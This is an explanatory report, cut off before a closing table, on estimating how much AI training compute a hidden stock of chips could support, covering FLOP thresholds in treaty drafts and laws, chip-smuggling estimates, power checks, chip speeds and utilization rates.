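# Estimating how much AI training a hidden stock of chips could support

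## The question and the equation that answers it

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The most powerful models of 2024 each took about 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Training on this scale requires thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers, so training compute is easier to regulate than most other aspects of AI. Laws in the European Union and California already refer to it, and proposed international agreements would limit it.

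Suppose such an agreement is in force and a state has hidden some of its chips. Inspectors can estimate how many are missing by comparing production and sales records with the state's declared inventory, but the agreement sets its limit in FLOP. To judge whether 10,000 missing chips are a serious matter, someone has to work out how large a model the state could train with them, and how soon.

An agreement could avoid this conversion by limiting something else, but the alternatives are worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently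 predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations used in training, which is relatively easy to define and measure. A limit on chips alone would also restrict running existing models, which uses the same chips and which the treaty permits. The draft therefore states its training limits in FLOP and relies on chip tracking to verify them.

Inspectors can look at what declared chips are doing, but they have no such access to hidden ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. With a hidden stock, an inspector has evidence of the data centers and must infer the training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the search for hidden data centers, or for large scattered collections of chips, as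 a separate task from checking what declared chips do.

### Three thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty sets the lowest of the three thresholds that come up most often. It would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. The draft therefore also limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 1e23 FLOP. All of these thresholds are cautious guesses, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

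The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "systemic risk", but does not prohibit such models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, with tens of models about to exceed the threshold, but that it had made no commitment.

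California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations. Like the EU's figure, this one covers more than the first long round of training. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the act. The smallest of the three numbers, a hundredth of California's, is the only one that would work as a ceiling.

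### What a training run does, and what a chip does

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or parts of longer ones. In a training run, software feeds the model tokens from a large collection of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. The treaty draft uses "training" more broadly, for any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning on specialized data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

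Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor with many small arithmetic units that do the multiplications and additions in parallel. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a stated peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (9.89e14 FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, especially because some writers use "FLOPS" for both. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster, while FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, just as kilometers per hour measure speed and kilometers measure distance. A slow cluster can reach any FLOP total if it runs long enough. A limit in FLOP therefore translates into a number of chips only for a given length of time, which is why the treaty draft also limits undeclared clusters to the capacity of 16 H100s.

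### Six operations per parameter per token

The amount of arithmetic a model needs follows from its size and the amount of text it processes. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip performs two operations per token for each parameter *w*. It multiplies *w* by an input *x* and adds the product to a running sum.

The backward pass then carries the error back through the model, and it needs two products for each parameter. Multiplying the error by *x* shows how *w* ought to change, and the chip adds the result to a total that it keeps over many tokens. Multiplying the error by *w* shows how much of the blame belongs to the layer before, and again the chip adds the result to a sum. Each product costs one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the whole cycle takes six. The change to *w* itself happens only once per large batch of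 tokens and adds almost nothing. Hence

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12 = 7.5e22 FLOP. One H100 running at its full stated speed would take nearly two and a half years to do this much computation.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which is a small share of the total for large models unless the passages are very long. It also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, those that each token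 passes through, because the rest add no arithmetic for that token.

Counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones can greatly inflate the estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives 3.3e24 FLOP, in line with the 3e24 that Scher and colleagues cite. With all 671 billion, it would give 6e25, which is eighteen times too high and well over the EU's threshold, which the model did not reach.

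### From chips to FLOP

An inspector investigating a hidden project does not know the size of the model or the amount of training text, but can instead estimate the total training computation from the chips. The Commission's guidelines allow a developer to do this by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use, and utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver.

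One of the Commission's examples shows how much the result can depend on a guess. The developer of a language model with a billion parameters reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, which is 6.5e23 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 50%. The Commission does not check this figure against the 6-FLOP rule. Under that rule, a billion parameters need six billion operations per token, so 6.5e23 FLOP would correspond to about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest training set of any other language model in the same annex. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilization, or some of the hours went to other work.

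For a hidden stock it helps to pull such possibilities apart, since they have different causes and call for different evidence. The equation then has six factors:

**training FLOP = working chips × peak speed × utilization × availability × seconds × share of compute given to one model**

The example below assumes that 10,000 H100s run for one year. Its values illustrate the arithmetic, and the right-hand column shows the product after each step.

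| Factor | Meaning | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | Average number of functioning chips over the run | 10,000 | |
| Peak speed | The maker's stated FLOP/s, here for 16-bit numbers | 9.89e14 | 9.89e18 FLOP/s |
| Utilization | Share of peak speed that goes into operations the model requires | 0.35 | 3.46e18 FLOP/s |
| Availability | Share of calendar time in which the run makes progress that is kept | 0.90 | 3.12e18 FLOP/s |
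| Seconds | Run length, here one year | 3.15e7 | 9.8e25 FLOP |
| Share given to one model | Part of the work that goes into the model in question | 1 | 9.8e25 FLOP |

The answer is about 1e26 FLOP, which is roughly a hundred times MIRI's limit, ten times the EU's threshold, and just under California's. At this pace the project would pass 1e24 in under four days and 1e25 in just over five weeks. By the 6-FLOP rule, in a year it could train a dense model with a trillion parameters on about 16 trillion tokens of text.

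The equation can also be solved for the number of chips. With the other values unchanged, about 100 chips would reach 1e24 FLOP within the year. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100s, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, a stock large enough to break the treaty's limit in a year could be far smaller than one likely to be found.

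The product form also has a drawback, because a percentage error in any factor causes the same percentage error in the result. If utilization were 50% instead of 35%, the total would be about 43% higher. The European Commission asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30%, but developers can look up most of these quantities. An outsider will usually have to accept a wider range.

The rules also differ in what they count. Chips short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, and so does the equation, because its utilization covers only operations that the model mathematically requires. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have, while the treaty draft uses either the raw count or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

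### When the chips are in several places

The equation gives the number of operations performed. For a given quality of algorithms and data, that number is also a fair guide to how good the model will be if all the chips are at one site with fast links between them. It is less reliable if the chips are spread across several sites.

Links between distant sites are usually too slow for the constant exchange of data that ordinary training requires. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The copies diverge because each learns from different text, and merging them loses some of what they learned. Although every chip does its full share of arithmetic, the resulting model is somewhat worse than the same arithmetic would have produced at one site.

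A separate discount covers this loss:

**single-site equivalent compute = training FLOP × (1 − loss from training across sites)**

Single-site equivalent compute is the FLOP that would produce an equally good model if all the chips were at one site. With an illustrative loss of 20%, the 10,000 chips would still have performed 9.8e25 FLOP, but the model would match one trained with 7.9e25 FLOP at a single site. This loss excludes the time chips spend waiting for data from another site, which lowers utilization and is therefore already included in the first equation.

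Legal thresholds are based on the operations performed. In the AI Act the threshold is "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", in SB 53 it is a quantity of operations, and in the treaty draft it is the mathematical operations done. None of the three adjusts for inefficient training. This is practical because a developer can log operations and an inspector can estimate them from hardware, whereas the single-site equivalent depends on a comparison with a training run that never took place, and two honest experts could disagree widely about it.

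The model's quality depends on the second quantity, so comparisons between a hidden model and known ones should use it. Confusing the two quantities can reverse a finding. Suppose a state performs 1.1e24 FLOP across several sites and loses 20% to drift between copies of the model. The result is only as good as a model trained with 8.8e23 FLOP at a single site. If an analyst reports that lower figure, the run will appear to comply with a limit of 1e24 FLOP that the state has in fact broken.

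## Counting the chips and adding up their peak speed

The example assumed a stock of 10,000 H100s. In a real case, the chip count is usually the weakest part of the estimate because the analyst has no list of the hidden chips. The analyst may instead have two counts that should match but do not, or a few known cases from which to guess at the rest.

Most attempts to count hidden chips so far have focused on Nvidia chips smuggled into China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Several groups have tried to estimate how many chips got through anyway.

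### Estimating the flow from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 (90% confidence), with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated the flow at both ends. For the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The twelve cases it found add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of the H100e come from the $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro were charged with diverting and the chips that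 went missing at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Epoch AI first discounts these allegations, because courts haven't tested most of them and some of the chips may never have arrived. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of chips reached China, and for Megaspeed it allows for the possibility that none did. It then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have caught 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate from the export end is about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, since the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

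The other end is the gray market inside China, where journalists have interviewed sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and allows for more during the months in 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales up for the rest. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

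The model combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each distribution and averaging them, with somewhat more weight on the estimate from the export end. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate, even though no new evidence supports a higher one. If both methods err in the same direction, for instance because both rely on the same press reports, the true range is wider than the published one.

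An earlier estimate covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled small purchases through shell companies separately from large purchases by cloud companies that serve as fronts. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

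Epoch AI's count for the same year is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS count. The gap is wider in H100e because CNAS assumed that a third of the chips were older, slower A100s, while Epoch AI assumed about half that share. The CNAS count converts to 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's method, compared with 159,000 for Epoch AI's count.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* skips this step. It counts CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, on the grounds that smugglers would have favored the best chips, then adds 312,000 for 2025 to reach a total of 452,000. With the mix of chips that CNAS assumed, the 2024 figure would have been about a quarter smaller.

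Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. A state hiding chips from treaty inspectors would be unlikely to allow such advertising, so the second method would have little evidence to use. The first method would still be usable, but nobody has had the chance to measure its detection rate under those conditions.

### Records, inventories and prices

Comparing purchase records with an inventory gives a more direct count, but even that count can change a lot, as the Megaspeed case shows. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips,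 but it didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Epoch AI counted the 50,000 missing chips as 111,000 H100e, which is 39% of the total in its table of cases. If Nvidia did find them, the total falls to about 171,000 H100e. Grunewald also cites a report that a single intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, though some of these may be Megaspeed's. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 also changed, rising 30% from 240,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

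Trade statistics are broader but measure money rather than chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Part of such a gap can be innocent. China records where goods were made and other countries record where they sent them, so they record a server built in Taiwan and resold from Malaysia differently. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use price to tell these from AI servers. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is what an AI server costs.

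Converting dollars into chips requires assuming a price per chip. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case work out to about $31,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. One Chinese buyer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. If the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian figures is all AI servers, it equals about 100,000 chips at the first price and 64,000 at the second.

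Shipment documents give precise counts but cover few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which at these prices is a few hundred chips.

### What a state could hold back

Smugglers work around one government's export rules. A state preparing to break a treaty could plan ahead, but it would face inspectors with access to the manufacturers' records. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, tried to estimate how many chips a state could hide under these conditions for *Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China place nearly all their AI chips under mutual inspection.

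The group assumed a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. It estimated, with 80% confidence, that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project.

That median is more than twice Epoch AI's for smuggling, despite being a smaller share, because the scenario is set later. It has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, whereas Epoch AI's count for the major chip designers was about 20 million when ChinaTalk cited it. The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of 200 million. Applied to 20 million, the scenario's range of percentages would give between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor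 to the project, has inspectors missing 1.5% of existing chips, which is slightly above the top of the range and twice the median's share. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000 H100e. An analyst who uses one of these percentages needs to state which total it applies to and the date of that total.

The forecast rests on judgment, since no government has ever tried to hide chips from such a regime, but it gives a sense of scale. A stock of 10,000 H100s is about 0.05% of 20 million, half of the forecast's lower bound, and 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. National totals are uncertain by hundreds of thousands of chips, so they cannot show whether a stock of that size exists. To find out, an inspector needs evidence about particular shipments, owners or buildings.

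### From chips acquired to chips running

An H100 for large-scale training normally comes as a module on a board of eight, and the board needs a matching server with its own processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. The servers also need network cards, switches and cables. Some chips reach the gray market without this equipment. In the listings that CNAS found, lots of complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and lots of bare cards averaged about 400. The plug-in card version of the H100 is also slower than the server module, with a peak of about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second compared with 989 trillion.

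Many lots of smuggled chips are small. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer who collects 10,000 chips this way is likely to end up with several models and server types. Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

No public source measures what share of diverted chips ends up in working clusters, so any figure here is an assumption. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 chips lack servers and that the operator sets aside 3% of the rest as spares. That leaves about 9,200 to run. If the site can power only 8,300, the count is 8,300, because the scarcest item sets the limit. Multiplying the shortages together would overstate the loss, because a chip without a server needs no electricity. Spares can replace chips that fail later, but they should not also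 count as running from the first day.

Installation also takes time. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's computing capacity, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), allows six weeks to six months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use. An analyst who assumes the chips were in use from the day they disappeared will overstate the compute available in the first year, perhaps by half.

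### Checking the count against electricity

An upper limit on a site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run. A convenient rule is to divide the site's total power by 1.2 kilowatts per H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a matching estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW). By this rule, the 10,000 H100s in the example would need 12 MW.

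Other sources use different figures for power per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100e at about 10 MW, or 1.0 kilowatt each. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) puts the average consumption of 20,000 H100s at 32 MW, or 1.6 kilowatts each. The figures differ mostly because of what they include. According to Epoch AI, an H100's share of its server needs 1.275 kilowatts, and networking and other equipment bring this to about 1.45 kilowatts. Cooling and electrical losses then add 10% to 70%. These last figures are capacities at peak load, and average consumption is lower.

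A site with 12 megawatts could therefore hold 12,000 H100s at the lowest of these figures, 10,000 at 1.2 kilowatts and 7,500 at the highest. Using 1.2 kilowatts leans toward a high count, which is appropriate for estimating the maximum number of chips.

The check is most useful for ruling things out. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. They would have needed more than 100 MW, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in that case, half of them B200s. Based on Epoch AI's power figures for the H100 and for the GB200, a close relative of the B200, the equipment alone would need about 140 MW.

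Estimating the number of chips from their power use is riskier when the chip model is unknown. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips designed to comply with the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips, or one kilowatt each. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. At 2,090 watts per GB200, it would run only 720,000 chips, but their computing power would be equal to 1.8 million H100e. Newer chips thus mean fewer chips but more computing for a given power supply. The same supply could run more A100s but would support less computing, because A100s need about three and a half times as much power per H100e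 as GB200s.

### Peak speeds and the H100e

Once the chips are counted by model, looking up each model's speed gives the second factor in the equation. The table lists these speeds in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s) for three number formats, and each chip's value in H100e under two definitions.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
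| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 13,500 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 750–800 | about 1,520 | none | 0.77 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2.3 | 2.3 |
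| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The Nvidia and Google speeds are the makers' own figures, with Rubin's taken from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement. The Ascend's 8-bit speed follows from ChinaTalk's conversion of 650,000 chips into about 499,000 H100e. The A100's 8- and 4-bit speeds apply only to integer arithmetic. A faster format is not necessarily usable for training.

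Small differences between versions of a chip matter less than identifying the right chip model, but they affect published totals. The B200 runs about 10% faster inside Nvidia's GB200 system than on an ordinary server board. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100e, and its smuggling table evidently applies the same value to every B200. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China, are roughly as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but have different links between chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the B30A would have half the performance of a B300.

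Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both calculate H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by 1,979. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines it by "processing performance" instead. US export rules use a similar term for speed multiplied by the number of bits, using whichever number format gives the highest result. The choice of definition hardly matters for the H100, because halving the bits doubles its speed. But the B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so it would be worth 3.4 H100e by the export-rule measure, compared with 2.3 by 8-bit speed.

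All of these definitions measure only arithmetic speed. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, a task that depends more on memory. A stock of H20s therefore poses a small threat if used for training but a larger one if used for other purposes.

Take a hidden stock of 4,000 A100s, 5,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s. In 16-bit arithmetic:

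| Chip | Number | Peak speed of all of them (FLOP/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,000 | 1.25e18 | 1,260 |
| H100 | 5,000 | 4.95e18 | 5,000 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2.25e18 | 2,280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8.44e18 | about 8,500 |

The stock's 10,000 chips have a combined peak speed of about 8,500 H100s. With the other values from the example unchanged, a year of training comes to 8.4e25 FLOP instead of 9.8e25. The 1,000 B200s contribute nearly twice as much as the 4,000 A100s. If the stock had 4,000 B200s and 1,000 A100s instead, it would still have 10,000 chips, but the total would rise to about 14,400 H100e. An inspector who can learn only one more thing about a stock should therefore find out how many of the newest chips it contains.

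### Errors of a factor of two

The most common mistake is to use the chip's peak speed for sparse calculations. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 TFLOP/s "with sparsity", which assumes that two of every four numbers in a table are zero, so the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not produce tables like that, so the usable peak is half as high, at 1,979 TFLOP/s. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* correctly uses the lower figure in a footnote, and calculates that about 19,800 H100s would reach 1e27 FLOP in 740 days at 40% utilization. The sparse figure would have given 9,900.

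The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, at 989 TFLOP/s, the same calculation gives about 39,500 chips. Each answer is right for its own format, but an analyst who combines the speed from one with the utilization from the other will be wrong by a factor of two. Using the data sheet's 3,958 TFLOP/s for 16-bit training gives an error of a factor of four.

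This error can go unnoticed in H100e totals. For most chips in the table, the ratio to the H100 is the same at 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, so an analyst can multiply an 8-bit H100e total by the H100's 16-bit speed and get the right 16-bit total. This doesn't work for Rubin. A thousand Rubin chips are 8,800 H100e by 8-bit speed, and multiplying by 989 TFLOP/s gives 8.7e18 FLOP/s, but their real 16-bit speed is 4.0e18 FLOP/s. As such chips become more common, the safe method is to keep the count by model and add up the speeds in the format the project is likely to use.

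Counting dies as chips can also double an estimate. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and some products, including the B200, B300 and Ascend 910C, combine two in one package. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies through shell companies. Two million dies are enough for at most a million 910Cs, or about 770,000 H100e, but counting them as two million finished chips would give 1.5 million H100e. Even the lower figure is an upper limit, since each package also needs high-bandwidth memory and some dies are lost in assembly. By comparison, the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 single-die 910Bs, would take 1.9 million dies, though not all of those came from the same factory.

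The peak speeds of Huawei's chips are uncertain. Published 16-bit figures for the 910C range from about 750 to 800 TFLOP/s, a difference of about 7%. ChinaTalk's conversions contain a larger discrepancy. They count a 910B as 0.34 H100e and a 910C as 0.77, which is 14% more than two 910Bs, although the 910C is essentially two 910B dies in one package. Different versions of the 910B may explain the gap. A 14% discrepancy is small next to a factor of two, and there is more doubt about how much of the stated speed Huawei's hardware and software can deliver in practice.

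## Choosing a utilization rate

The 10,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak speed of 9.89e18 FLOP/s, but no large training run comes close to using all of it. The example assumed a utilization of 35%. Recent published figures range from below 20% to above 50%, partly because some teams use their chips more efficiently and partly because teams calculate utilization differently. An analyst has to separate these two causes before using a published figure.

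### How to measure it

An operator measures utilization by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes each second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind that model, gives the figures for one run. The run used 2,048 H800s, which processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each token requires 6 × 37e9 = 2.22e11 FLOP. Each chip therefore did 3.42e14 useful FLOP/s, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak of 9.89e14.

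Hardware utilization also counts operations that the chips repeat to save memory. A chip that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so its hardware utilization is a third higher than its model utilization. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia measures something close to hardware utilization, using counters in its chips that record how much of the time the matrix-multiplying circuits are active. For one image and video model on 256 GB200s, the counters gave 34%. The developers' own formula gave 26%, or 33% once it included the repeated forward pass. The equation leaves out repeated work, so the right number to use in it is 26%.

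Monitoring tools also report "GPU utilization", which is of little use here because it measures only the share of time in which the chip is running any program. A chip waiting for its memory still counts as busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this reading can stay high while model utilization drops. An inspector who finds a log showing chips 98% busy therefore cannot tell from it how much training they did.

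A utilization figure can be wrong even when it is labeled correctly. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips with a reported utilization of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet. The software had calculated this figure as if the model's experts used much larger tables than they did. The correct formula gave 18%.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Training a small model on a single chip can achieve high utilization. *Quartet II* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, reports 92% utilization for a model with 1.1 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. Utilization is usually below 50% for large models trained on thousands of chips.

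The H100's stated peak speed assumes that its matrix circuits run at 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but repeat one large 16-bit multiplication, limits on power and temperature held it to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that clock speed, it could deliver at most 74% of its stated peak.

Much of the remaining loss comes from work other than matrix multiplication. A large multiplication uses each number it fetches from memory many times, but simpler steps, such as rescaling a layer's output, use each number only once or twice, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that multiplications take about 70% of training time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. The experts in DeepSeek-V3 are small, and small multiplications leave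 many of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Sorting tokens and sending them to the right experts also adds about 9% to the time for each layer.

Chips also wait for data from other chips. In its technical report on the model, DeepSeek (2024) estimated that exchanging tokens between experts on different machines would take about as long as the computation. Its engineers hid nearly all of this delay by computing on one group of tokens while sending another. This required 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication instead of arithmetic.

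Utilization also falls when a model is too large for one chip and its layers are split across several in a chain, or pipeline. The last chips sit idle until the first results reach them, and the first chips run out of work before the last ones finish. DeepSeek-V3's training lost about 2.1 seconds of every 19.9-second step this way, or about a tenth.

Mixture-of-experts models can also lose time when too many tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips holding the other experts have to wait. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes a training system designed to handle such surges. In its tests, such surges sharply reduced the utilization of two competing systems.

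### A percentage of what?

The DeepSeek-V3 run shows how much the figure depends on the peak speed in the denominator. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation takes three steps:

- The model required 3.29e24 FLOP, as calculated earlier from its active parameters and training tokens.
- At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 2.664e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 = 9.48e24 FLOP in that time, so utilization was 35%.
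- At their 8-bit peak, they could have performed twice as much, so utilization was 17%.

Either utilization rate gives the right total if the analyst multiplies it by the peak it was calculated from, although 17% may seem more accurate because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying a rate by the other peak causes the factor-of-two error described earlier.

The earlier estimate of 19,800 H100s for a run of 1e27 FLOP assumes 40% of the 8-bit peak, which looks optimistic compared with the 17% that DeepSeek achieved in the same number format. At DeepSeek's rate, a project would need about 46,000 H100s.

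The numerator varies too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the same DeepSeek run's utilization at 38.9% or 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, depending on which operations are counted. Both figures include the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the 6-FLOP rule leaves out. The 43.7% figure counts every pair of tokens, while the 38.9% figure counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, the only ones the model needs. The compute totals for most known models come from the 6-FLOP rule, so 35% is the figure to use when comparing a hidden run with them.

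DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly its stated rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The total therefore seems to have been calculated from the rate. If so, it leaves out any time when the run was down, and an analyst who adopts the 35% utilization rate still has to reduce it to account for downtime.

Utilization figures for 4-bit training can look implausibly high when they are measured against a chip's 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86% utilization on that basis for an 8-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, the 4-bit peak is at least four times the 16-bit peak, so the same run used at most 22% of the 4-bit peak.

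### What developers have disclosed

The table shows several recent utilization figures, all as shares of the 16-bit peak. The third column uses each source's own count of operations, and the fourth recalculates utilization with the 6-FLOP rule.

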